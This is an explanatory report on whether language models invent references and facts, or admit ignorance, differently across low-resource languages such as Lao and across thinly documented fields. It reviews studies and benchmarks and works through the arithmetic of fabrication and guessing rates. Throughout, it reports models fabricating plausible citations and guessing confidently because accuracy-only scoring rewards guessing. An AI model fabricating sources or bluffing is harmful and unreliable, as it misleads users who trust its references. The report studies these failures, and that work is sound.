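# Whether a language model's honesty about unknown sources varies with language and with thinly documented fields

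## How a model can invent a source or admit that it does not know one

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, and people now use such models to answer questions, draft articles and find literature. When a user asks for a source or a fact that the model does not know, it may invent a reference, complete with authors, a journal and a year, or it may reply that it knows of no reliable source.

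Whether a model invents a source or admits that it does not know one could depend on the language and subject of the question. Training text is plentiful in English and scarce in Lao, Khmer or Icelandic, and some subjects have a vast literature while others have a few dozen papers. If a Lao speaker receives more invented sources than an English speaker, the model may know less in Lao, but it may also be less ready to admit in Lao what it does not know. Counting invented sources is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

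Such counts go back to the first year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had two versions of ChatGPT write 84 short literature reviews and looked up all 636 works cited. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references, and the newer GPT-4 had invented 18%.

### How a reference comes out piece by piece

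A model that answers from memory draws only on what training left in it and looks nothing up. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the step repeats. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, write the probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* as the product of these steps:

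$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

A model asked for a study of rice farming in one Lao province can invent a citation one piece at a time. It starts with a surname, probably one that fits the region or the subject. It then adds a title in the words that titles on the topic tend to use, a journal that prints such work, and a year from the period when most such work was published. The last piece is the identifier, often a DOI (a permanent code for a publication). The DOI's opening characters depend on the publisher, but the rest cannot be predicted from the preceding text. Each piece fits the ones before it, but no step checks that a publication matching all of them exists.

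An early error can also lead a model to make more errors. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 would give a wrong answer and then support it with false claims, although ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 87%, when asked about them separately. The study used ordinary questions, so applying its finding to references is an analogy, but a reference has the same structure because its title has to fit the invented surname that comes before it.

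The form of a reference is much easier to learn than its content. The order of author, year, title and journal recurs in millions of reference lists, but the fact that a person published a particular title in a particular year may appear in only a handful of places, and it can't be worked out from a rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare spelling, which has patterns a model can learn, with birthdays, which have none. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 equally plausible wrong ones. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, count references among such arbitrary facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, each gave a different title and year. The titles were plausible for a computer scientist, but all the titles and years were wrong.

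The errors follow the same pattern, since a journal's name appears in thousands of references but a page range appears in very few. In the 2023 reviews, every reference followed American Psychological Association style, apart from small slips such as wrong capital letters, and 98% of the invented articles named a real journal. When GPT-4 cited a real work, it got the title wrong in 3% of cases and the volume, issue or page numbers wrong in 13% of articles and chapters.

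For *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) collected 17,443 references that four models wrote from memory. In every condition, their software could match at most 47.5% of a model's references to real works. One condition required works from a set span of years. Hardly any reference had a year outside the span, but most of the works could not be traced. For Claude Sonnet, the best of the four models, the share that the software could match fell from 38% to 12%.

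### Four kinds of answer

A model asked for a source can respond in four ways. It may give a correct reference. It may name a real work but get details wrong, such as the year or a coauthor. It may fabricate a complete-looking reference to a work that does not exist. Or it may decline, saying that it does not know or cannot supply a reliable source, which researchers also call abstention.

Citing a real work with wrong details is a lesser fault than inventing one, since a reader can usually still find the work, so the two need separate counts. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which sorts answers in much this way, found that among references that led to a real paper, the journal was right in 97.1% but the author list in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had usually kept the first author and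 invented the rest. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that models with web search sometimes got a single field wrong and sometimes got author, title and venue all wrong together, in effect swapping the whole entry for another.

The line between a misdescribed source and an invented one depends partly on how a study checks references. Walters and Wilder counted a work as real if its title and authors matched or nearly matched. Zhao and colleagues used software to classify references and labelled the doubtful ones "unresolved". When they checked 35 of these by hand, 16 were invented, 4 were real and 15 remained doubtful. An automatic check cannot distinguish a real article that no index lists from an invented one, so it will tend to overstate invention in subjects that databases cover badly.

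### Low-resource languages and thinly documented fields

A low-resource language here means one with little text in the data on which developers train models. Researchers have no agreed threshold. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that use the term and found definitions based on politics and money, people and devices, data and software, and how much say speakers have in what gets built. Data was the most common criterion, but the papers differed over which kind. They most often cited a lack of labelled examples (39.8%) and far less often a lack of online text (6.9%). *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) reproduces an older list by Besacier and colleagues of things such a language may lack, including a stable spelling, a web presence and electronic dictionaries. *In Data or Invisible*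 (2026) identifies only one numerical scale, by Joshi and colleagues, which compares the number of annotated text collections in a language with its number of Wikipedia articles.

A language can be low-resource without being small. Quechua has millions of speakers, but researchers still class it as low-resource, as they do Amharic. Assamese has an old and rich literature but few language tools.

A thinly documented field has few publications, or has publications that other authors seldom cite and libraries seldom index or put online. Each citation repeats the reference, which gives a model another chance to learn it. Rao and Callison-Burch use citation counts to classify individual papers. The "popular" papers in their test have a median of 500 to 3,567 citations, depending on the discipline, and the "low-citation" papers have a median of 0 to 7. Both groups come from the same disciplines,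 including medicine, so a field that is well documented overall can still have thinly documented parts.

Low-resource languages and thinly documented subjects often occur together. A question about irrigation in a Lao district is likely to be in Lao, and little about it may exist online in any language. But a question in Lao about aspirin and heart attacks combines a low-resource language with one of the best documented subjects, and a question in English about the dialect of a single mountain valley combines a high-resource language with a thinly documented subject. Even a large body of scholarship may be missing from the training text if it is on paper in a language that few people digitise. A test that changes language and subject together cannot show which of them caused a difference in the model's honesty. Asking the same questions in several languages at least keeps the subject constant.

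### Knowing less and admitting less

The *fabrication rate* is the share of all requests that a model answers with an invented source or fact. The *guessing rate* is narrower: of the cases in which the model does not know, the share in which it answers anyway. If every guess is wrong, then

**fabrication rate = share not known × guessing rate.**

To prove this, suppose a model does not know the answer to *U* of *N* requests and guesses on *G* of those. Then *G*/*N* equals *U*/*N* times *G*/*U*. The proof also assumes that guesses are wrong, which is nearly true for references, because a guess almost never matches a real title, author and year by luck. The assumption fails for true-or-false questions, where half of all blind guesses are right.

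To see how far the two rates can differ, suppose a model receives 1,000 requests in each of three languages and always answers correctly when it knows the answer.

| Language | Known | Not known | Guesses | Declines | Fabrication rate | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 10% | 50% |
| B | 300 | 700 | 350 | 350 | 35% | 50% |
| C | 800 | 200 | 180 | 20 | 18% | 90% |

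Users of B encounter three and a half times as many invented sources as users of A because the model knows less in B, although it is equally honest in both. In C the model knows as much as in A and almost never admits ignorance, yet its fabrication rate is far lower than in B. The number of declined requests would also be a misleading measure of honesty, since the model declines 350 times in B and 100 times in A despite being equally ready to admit ignorance in both.

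In this report, "honest" means ready to admit ignorance, and the guessing rate is the closest measure of it. The term does not imply that a dishonest model intends to deceive anyone. A model can produce a false reference without any internal representation that it is false, and the definition covers that case too.

Real models differ in the way that A and C do. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered 38.80% of the questions correctly. Llama invented an answer to 30.00% of the questions and Gemma to 58.67%. Dividing these figures by the 61.2% that each model failed to answer correctly gives guessing rates of about 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma.

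Researchers call a plausible false statement a hallucination, but they define "hallucination rate" in different ways. *KGHaluBench* measures hallucinations as a share of all questions, which makes its rate a fabrication rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures wrong answers as a share of all questions the model failed to answer correctly, which is close to the guessing rate. On its 6,000 questions, GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly and had a rate of 26%. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to 49% of all questions and Haiku to 22%, even though Haiku answered fewer questions correctly. Among newer models, the most accurate is still not the one with the lowest hallucination rate. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*,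 at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

A model can easily get a low guessing rate by declining every question. Declining when it does know the answer is called *over-refusal*, which the identity above does not include. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that never answered would have ranked fourth of 36 on their main index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

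*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. Expected calibration error is the usual measure of the mismatch. Good calibration makes well-placed admissions possible, because a model could decline to answer whenever its confidence fell below some level. But it doesn't guarantee them, since a model may correctly assign 5% confidence to a title and still print it.

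### Why "not known" is hard to observe

To calculate the guessing rate, an evaluator needs to know how many sources the model does not know, which is impossible to determine from the answers alone. A wrong answer is fair evidence of ignorance, but a model may refuse even when it knows the source. Suppose that in language A the model also declined 100 of the 800 requests it could have answered. An evaluator who took every refusal for ignorance would count 100 guesses and 200 refusals and report a guessing rate of 33% instead of 50%, mistaking over-refusal for honesty. If over-refusal is more common in one language than in another, it could create an apparent difference in honesty where there is none, or hide a real one.

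Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, address this by letting a model decline questions in a first round, then asking it the declined questions again with instructions to answer and checking how many it gets right. They use the results to estimate a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. Prompts that urged more or less caution changed the refusal rate a great deal but the index only slightly. Because the index measures whether a model declines the right questions rather than how many it declines, a model could score well by declining only the questions it was most likely to get wrong, and still guess at many others.

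A model may know an answer that it does not give, even when it is forced to answer. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models, then scored the answers with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. They therefore treat knowledge as a matter of degree and define it as the share of pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one scores higher. The result depends on whether the scores come from the model's output or from its internal state. Most evaluations use a cruder measure, in which "not known" means that the model failed to give the right answer under one prompt in one language. A model may fail in Lao on a fact that it gives readily in English.

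## Four explanations of why honesty might be uneven

A model might invent more sources in Lao than in English, or more about a mountain dialect than about aspirin, for four main reasons. The training text may contain too little for the model to learn the facts. Developers may have trained the model in ways that reward guessing. The model may internally register that it lacks an answer but say so less often in some languages. Or much of the reported difference may come from how researchers measure it. All four can be true at once. Scarce text raises the share of requests that a model cannot answer, rewards and habits of expression affect how often it guesses, and faulty counting distorts measurements of either rate.

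### Too little training text

A model cannot recall facts that are missing from its training text. Kalai and Vempala also proved, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, that a model that imitates its training text well must produce false statements at a certain minimum rate, which depends on how many facts appear in the text exactly once.

Suppose that the text consists of *n* documents, each stating one true but arbitrary fact, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next document from the same source will state a fact that none of the *n* documents contains. We can estimate it by treating each document in turn as if it were the next one and checking whether any of the others states the same fact. The share of documents whose fact would have been new equals the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by *n*. This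 is called the Good–Turing estimate, and it comes close to the missing mass when *n* is large.

A model that learns to predict text also learns to reproduce its statistics. If 60% of new documents in a field state a fact that the training text lacks, then about 60% of the model's statements about the field will also be absent from the training text. Kalai and Vempala call such a model calibrated, meaning that it produces each kind of statement about as often as it occurs in real text, not that its confidence matches its accuracy.

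Most of these new statements will be false. For every real article there are countless plausible articles that nobody wrote, and if the facts are arbitrary, nothing in the training text helps the model to distinguish a true unseen statement from a false one. Putting the steps together gives the bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{share of false statements} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} \;-\; \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

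Suppose two fields each have a million statements in the training text. In the well-covered field, 5% of the statements give a fact that appears nowhere else, and in the thin field 60% do. The last term is 7/√1,000,000, or 0.7 percentage points. The term before it is close to zero for references, because there are so many possible false ones. At least 4.3% of a calibrated model's statements about the well-covered field must then be false, and at least 59.3% of those about the thin field. But a thin field rarely has a million statements. With 10,000, the last term grows to 7 points, which lowers the minimum to 53% for the thin field and leaves no minimum above zero for a well-covered field of the same size.

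Kalai and Vempala also prove the bound separately for different types of facts, which makes it reasonable to compare fields in this way. They construct a calibrated model whose share of false statements is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so the bound can't be improved much.

The original proof covers only models that generate text without a prompt. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extends it to models that respond to prompts and to training text that includes admissions of ignorance. The extension also makes the bound useful for birthdays. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, the third term of the original bound subtracts 300/364, or 82 percentage points, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The corresponding term in the new bound subtracts only 2/364, about half a point. If 20% of the birthdays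 in a large training text appear only once, a newly trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Controlled simulations by Miao and Kearns in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) support the relationship. False statements increased roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. When they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, miscalibration rose and the share of false statements fell by half in some cases. This is consistent with the bound, in which higher miscalibration lowers the minimum share of false statements.

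#### Why declining escapes the bound

A model can escape the bound by declining to answer, because declining makes it miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. In the thin field, suppose a model writes "I don't know" in the 60% of cases where a calibrated model would produce an unseen statement. Text in the field almost never contains that sentence, so the model's output differs from real text by 60 percentage points. The minimum falls to 60 − 60 = 0, and the model can avoid false statements. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that has a calculator and a fixed database of answers and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

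The bound therefore applies to a model that has gone through only pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then turn the model into an assistant through further training, called post-training, and can teach it to decline to answer. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show good calibration on a multiple-choice test before post-training and worse calibration afterwards.

#### Whether references are rare enough

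The bound applies less clearly to references than to birthdays. Kalai and Vempala expect few references to appear only once, because even an uncited paper is often listed on its author's CV, on an institution's web page and in several indexes. If so, it is not statistically inevitable that a model will invent titles. But this reasoning assumes that authors and institutions publicise their work online. A report printed by a provincial office in Laos may have no such listings, so the share of references that appear only once could be much higher in thinly documented fields. The bound also counts only facts that the source of the training documents can produce. Undigitised Lao scholarship that never reaches this kind of text therefore does not raise the minimum, however often users ask about it.

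The proof also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Real fields have patterns, such as a prolific author who always writes about the same district. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without part of this assumption, the error term grows with the number of training documents, and the bound eventually guarantees nothing.

Limited capacity could also explain why models invent answers about thinly documented subjects, even when the relevant facts appear more than once in the training data. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter (a number adjusted during training). At that rate, a model with eight billion parameters could hold about two gigabytes of knowledge across all languages. The paper also cites Kandpal and colleagues, who found that a model's accuracy on a question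 correlated strongly with the number of training documents that mention its subject. Yin and colleagues found that common facts can suppress the recall of related rare ones. A model might therefore have read about a minor Lao historian several times and still name a better-known Thai one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) concludes from a study by Linardon and colleagues that models are more likely to invent references on subjects with sparse training data.

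### Training and tests that reward guessing

Scarcity can explain why a model lacks an answer, but not why an assistant that could decline gives one anyway. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". They prove that guessing then has a higher expected score than declining, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and a wrong answer loses no points.

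A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold chosen by the examiner. If the chance of being right is *c*, the expected score for answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

This is above zero when *c*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *c*)*t*. Subtracting −*ct* from both sides leaves *c* > *t*, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

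With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2, and the 2026 version corrects it.) If a model has a 20% chance of being right, its expected score from guessing is 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, compared with +0.2 under right-or-wrong marking.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at a 20% chance | Expected score at an 80% chance |
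|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong marking) | 0 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

Few influential tests have such a penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests of science, mathematics, programming and other tasks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but judging by its marking guide, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains some invented details. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument about mostly the same tests.

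OpenAI's web summary of Kalai and colleagues' work shows how accuracy scores can hide guessing. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, but among the questions each model did not answer correctly, o4-mini guessed on 99% and GPT-5-thinking-mini on 33%.

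In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a remedy. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell for every model. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% of all questions (calculated from the published scores). A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy, even though it removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors.

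The models also guessed too much when they were told the scoring rules. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Developers have since greatly reduced guessing, at least on some tests. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that pressure from accuracy scores does not make frequent guessing unavoidable.

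This argument is weaker for references. A guessed birthday is right once in 365 attempts, but a guessed title for a particular article is almost never right, so right-or-wrong marking gives the model almost no reward for guessing. The explanation could still hold in two ways. A model may learn to guess from questions where guesses are often right, such as multiple-choice ones, and then guess at references too. Or it may receive points for false references that the examiner fails to catch. Several of the ten tests use a language model as the examiner, and Kalai and colleagues note that these examiners sometimes accept confident wrong answers.

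OpenAI concedes in its summary that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Tests influence which models and training methods developers choose, so their effect on a model's behaviour depends on what developers do. Training experiments provide more direct evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" changes how often a model answers wrongly.

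Right-or-wrong marking works the same way in every language, so it can't by itself explain a higher guessing rate in Lao. OpenAI's summary uses a hypothetical example about a language with little training text to show that admitting ignorance can require less ability than answering correctly. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some Māori has to work out how confident it should be. If that is right, a lack of training text doesn't justify guessing, and the hardest cases may be languages that a model has learned moderately well.

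### Ignorance that a model expresses unevenly

Inconsistent answers can show that a model lacks a piece of information even when it doesn't decline to answer. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn.

If models admit such uncertainty more reliably in English than in Lao, Lao speakers will receive more guesses even where the model knows equally little in both languages. Xiao and colleagues provide the main support for this explanation in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025), which reports that a model's middle and upper-middle layers hold information, in a similar form across languages, about whether a question exceeds its knowledge. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual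 Feedback* (2024), Feng and colleagues studied behaviour instead, comparing nine existing ways of deciding when a model should abstain with four of their own. They used general-knowledge and common-sense questions from collections by Lai and colleagues, machine-translated from English into 26 other languages, seven of them low-resource.

Post-training is the most likely source of such a difference. Suppose developers use mostly English examples to teach a model to decline questions it can't answer. The model could learn to say "I don't know" when it has internal signs of ignorance, or it could learn to say it only in response to certain kinds of English question. It would behave the same way in English in either case, but what it learned in the second case would help little in Lao.

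For example, suppose a model is asked 200 questions that it cannot answer in either English or Lao. A probe of the model's internal state correctly detects its ignorance on 180 questions in English and 175 in Lao. The model declines to answer 150 times in English and 60 times in Lao, so it guesses on 25% of the questions in English and 70% in Lao. Its internal state is almost equally informative in both languages, so nearly all of the gap in guessing arises between that state and the answer.

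If the probe instead identified only 70 cases in Lao, the model would have little to express, and teaching it more Lao phrases for admitting ignorance would not help much. Even a successful probe shows only that a researcher can extract the information from the model's activations. It does not prove that the model uses that information when producing an answer.

### How researchers count, and what they ask for

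Some of the reported difference between languages could come from the measurement tools rather than the models. Researchers who study thousands of answers usually use software to find the false statements, and it makes different mistakes in different languages. Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš therefore measured a detector's performance in 30 languages for *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) and used the results to correct their estimates.

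The correction can be large. A detector's *precision* is the share of flagged statements that are really false, and its *recall* is the share of false statements that it flags. The number of flags times precision, divided by recall, estimates the number of false statements. If the detector flags 200 statements in each of two languages, and has 90% precision and 60% recall in the first, the estimate for the first is 300 false statements. If it has 60% precision and 80% recall in the second, the estimate there is 150, half as many.

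Answer length can have a similar effect. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing a falsehood, then 19% of four-sentence answers contain at least one, compared with 46% of twelve-sentence answers. A researcher who counts answers containing any error would conclude that the model invents far more in the language where it writes longer answers. Counting errors per sentence or per claim removes this problem. It is less certain how much length matters in practice, since Islam and colleagues found no overall correlation between a model's response length and its hallucination rate.

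Researchers also need something to check answers against. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, had models write biographies in 19 languages and compared the biographies with Wikipedia pages. They found differences between high- and low-resource languages, but described such evaluation as difficult. One reason is that a true detail counts as an error if the Wikipedia page omits it, so a short page makes a model look less accurate.

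Incomplete indexes have the same effect on checks of references. Suppose a model gives 90 real references and 10 invented ones in each of two fields. If an index lists 95% of the real works in the well-documented field, an automatic check will fail to find 14 or 15 of the 100 references. If it lists only 60% of those in the thinly documented field, the check will fail to find 46. The model invents references equally often in both fields, but the check makes it appear to invent about three times as many in the thinly documented one.

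The guessing rate can also be mismeasured. Software that searches for "I don't know" may miss an unfamiliar or ungrammatical refusal in Lao and count it as a wrong answer. The model would then appear less honest in Lao only because of this error.

The form of the request can also affect both the model's real behaviour and the count. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, attribute the differences they found to "task structure rather than simply topic difficulty". A user who demands ten recent articles from peer-reviewed journals gives the model little room to decline, and if the field has only four such articles, the model can't honestly supply ten. Researchers who use the same demand for every field may attribute errors to the subject that a looser request would have avoided.

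### What each explanation predicts

None of these papers frames its argument in terms of both the fabrication rate and the guessing rate. This report's author derived the predictions in the table by taking each of the four explanations alone.

| Explanation | Fabrication rate as data thin out | Guessing rate as data thin out | What else one should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Rises with the share not known | Stays the same | The rise follows how often facts appear in training text |
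| Scoring | Rises, most steeply in models that guess most | High everywhere after right-or-wrong training; steady or falling after training with penalties | Models differ more than languages do |
| Uneven expression | Rises even if the share not known is the same | Rises in low-resource languages, but not in thin subjects within one language | Probes detect ignorance about equally well across languages |
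| Measurement and task | Reported rate rises more than the true rate | True rate stays the same when requests are alike, though the reported one may rise | The gap shrinks with hand checks and matched requests |

A rising fabrication rate is consistent with all four explanations, so it can't be used to distinguish between them. The guessing rate is more informative, but it can stay the same under both the scarcity and scoring explanations. To test the scoring explanation, researchers need to compare models with different training, or change the penalty and check whether the guessing rate changes.

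After training with penalties, a model's guessing rate may fall as data become scarcer, because its confidence should drop and exceed the threshold for fewer of its wrong answers. This requires its confidence to be reliable in languages and subjects it has seldom encountered. If confidence is least reliable where a model knows a little, as the Māori example suggests, the guessing rate could instead be highest with a moderate amount of data and lower with very little or a lot.

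Varying language and subject separately can distinguish uneven expression from scarcity. If expression is the problem, the model should readily admit ignorance when asked in English about a mountain dialect, and guess more when asked in Lao a question about aspirin that it cannot answer. If scarcity is the only problem, it should guess equally often in both cases.

When more than one explanation is correct, their effects on the fabrication rate multiply. In the earlier example of three languages, the fabrication rate was 10% in A, 35% in B, where the model knew less, and 18% in C, where it guessed more. If the model knew as little in a fourth language as in B and guessed as often as in C, its fabrication rate there would be 70% × 90%, or 63%. Compared with A, knowing less adds 25 percentage points by itself and guessing more adds 8, but together they add 53. The remaining 20 points arise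 only when the model both knows less and guesses more, so no study can assign them to one cause.

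## Whether models invent more in languages with little data

Studies disagree on whether models invent more in languages with little data. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš) covered 30 languages and found no relation between the amount of text a language has online and the share of invented content in a model's answers. In 2024, Chataigner and colleagues compared biographies in 19 languages and found that models were less accurate in lower-resource languages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) used a test called MultiWikiQHalluA and found a similar gap between English, German, Danish and Icelandic.

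| Study | Languages and models | Task | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | 30 languages; 11 open models of up to 9 billion parameters | Long answers from memory to questions about Wikipedia articles | Estimated share of tokens that are invented | Averages of 7–12%, depending on the model; no correlation with a language's resources |
| Chataigner and colleagues | 19 languages; 6 open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters | Biographies of 485 people from memory | Share of statements that Wikipedia supports | 72% in English, 48% in the lowest-resource group |
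| Thoresen and Smart | 4 languages; 5 open models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Answers to questions about an article that the model has in front of it | Share of tokens that a detector flags as unsupported | 1–3% in English, 15–36% in Icelandic |

The percentages are not comparable across rows because the studies count errors differently. If a twelve-token answer gives three facts about a person and gets only the year of birth wrong, by one token, the error rate is 8% by tokens, 33% by facts, and 100% by answers containing any error. Only the differences between languages within a study are informative.

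### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Islam and colleagues built a detector because they could not afford human checks in 30 languages. The detector, a version of Llama-3-8B, takes an answer and a Wikipedia text and marks the tokens it classifies as invented. They trained it on about 30,000 English examples containing deliberate errors, machine-translated into every language in the study. They then had GPT-4 write answers with planted errors in each language and counted how many of those errors the detector found.

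This gave them the detector's precision *P* and recall *R* for each language. If the detector marks *H* of the *N* tokens in a model's answers, the estimated rate is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{P \times H}{R \times N}.$$

Multiplying by precision (*P*) removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall (*R*) adds the invented tokens that the detector missed. For example, suppose the detector marks 50 tokens out of 1,000. If its precision is 80%, 40 of those are invented. If its recall is 50%, those 40 are half of all the invented tokens, so the total is 80 and the rate is 8%.

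After this correction, the rate was lowest in Sindhi, at 5.83%, even though the Sindhi Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. It was highest in Hebrew, at 16.81%. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with a language's number of Wikipedia articles or its share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

Most of the gap between Sindhi and Hebrew comes from the correction. The detector's precision was almost the same in both languages, at 82% and 83%, but it found 69% of the planted errors in Sindhi and only 33% in Hebrew. The formula therefore multiplies the raw rate by about 1.2 in Sindhi and 2.5 in Hebrew. Working backwards gives raw rates of roughly 4.9% and 6.7%. The Hebrew rate is thus about a third higher than the Sindhi rate before the correction and almost three times as high after it. Such a large correction may well be right for a detector that misses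 two errors in three, but it makes the Hebrew estimate depend heavily on how many errors the detector misses. If the detector found 50% of the errors in real Hebrew answers, the estimate would fall from 17% to 11%.

Islam and colleagues checked their method against human labels in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, all high-resource languages. They had no human labels for Sindhi or Hebrew. They estimated rates for three models in each of the five languages, first using GPT-4's record of the errors it had planted and then using the human labels, and the two sets of 15 estimates had a correlation of 0.83. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because switching to human labels multiplies all three models' rates in a language by the same number, so the comparison tests only five multipliers. The switch also changed some estimates considerably. For Llama, the German estimate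 fell from 10.6% to 8.0% and the Turkish one rose from 11.8% to 13.2%, which widened the gap between them from about one percentage point to about five.

The human annotators also read text in which GPT-4 had planted errors, so the correction assumes that the detector does equally well on errors that models make on their own. Precision is especially unlikely to carry over, because it depends on how common errors are. If a detector catches 80% of invented tokens and wrongly marks 2% of sound ones, its precision is 94% in a text where 30% of the tokens are invented, but 68% in a text where 5% are. A researcher who measured precision on the first text and applied it to the second would estimate a rate of 7% instead of 5%. The overestimate grows with the number of false alarms, so it could differ from one language to another.

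Errors of this kind add noise to the estimates, which makes correlations harder to detect. The lack of a correlation across 30 languages would be stronger evidence that models invent equally often in all of them if the individual rates were more certain.

### Which questions the 30-language study asked

The questions also differed between languages, because Islam and colleagues drew articles at random from each language's own Wikipedia and asked GPT-4 to write two questions about each article. They accepted only articles of at least 2,000 characters that several people had edited and that had no warning tag such as "Unreferenced". This gave them 984 articles in 797 categories for German and 519 articles in 224 categories for Sindhi.

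These filters made the reference texts more likely to be correct, but they also removed much of what makes a low-resource language difficult. A subject with a long, well-edited article in Sindhi is one of the better documented subjects in that language, and English or Urdu pages may cover it too, so a model may know the answer from text in another language. The study doesn't cover questions asked in Sindhi about a village that has no article, where the scarcity explanation predicts the most invention.

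The selection of languages has a similar limitation. The researchers left out Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil because even the best models of the time wrote them badly, which would have made the planted errors unreliable. English is not among the 30 languages either. The study therefore omits the language with the most training text and several with the least, although the range from German to Sindhi is still wide.

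Islam and colleagues scored whether the content of an answer was correct and did not count omissions. Asked about the history of a fort, a model might give its builder, its date and three sieges in German, but say only that it is an old fort in Sindhi. The Sindhi answer is nearly useless, but it has a lower rate of invention. The models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better, and so produced more invented tokens in total in those languages.

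The detector's categories also cover more than invention. They include opinions ("subjective") and statements that the reference text neither confirms nor contradicts ("unverifiable"), which together made up about a third of the passages that human annotators marked. The reference text was only the opening summary of each article, so a true detail from later in the article could count as unverifiable. How often this happens depends on how much the editors of each language's Wikipedia put into their summaries.

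Even with these weaknesses, the result is evidence against the idea that models invent far more in every low-resource language and on every subject. A difference as large as 5% versus 50% in error rates would probably have shown up despite the noise. The study provides much less evidence about subjects that a language's Wikipedia doesn't cover.

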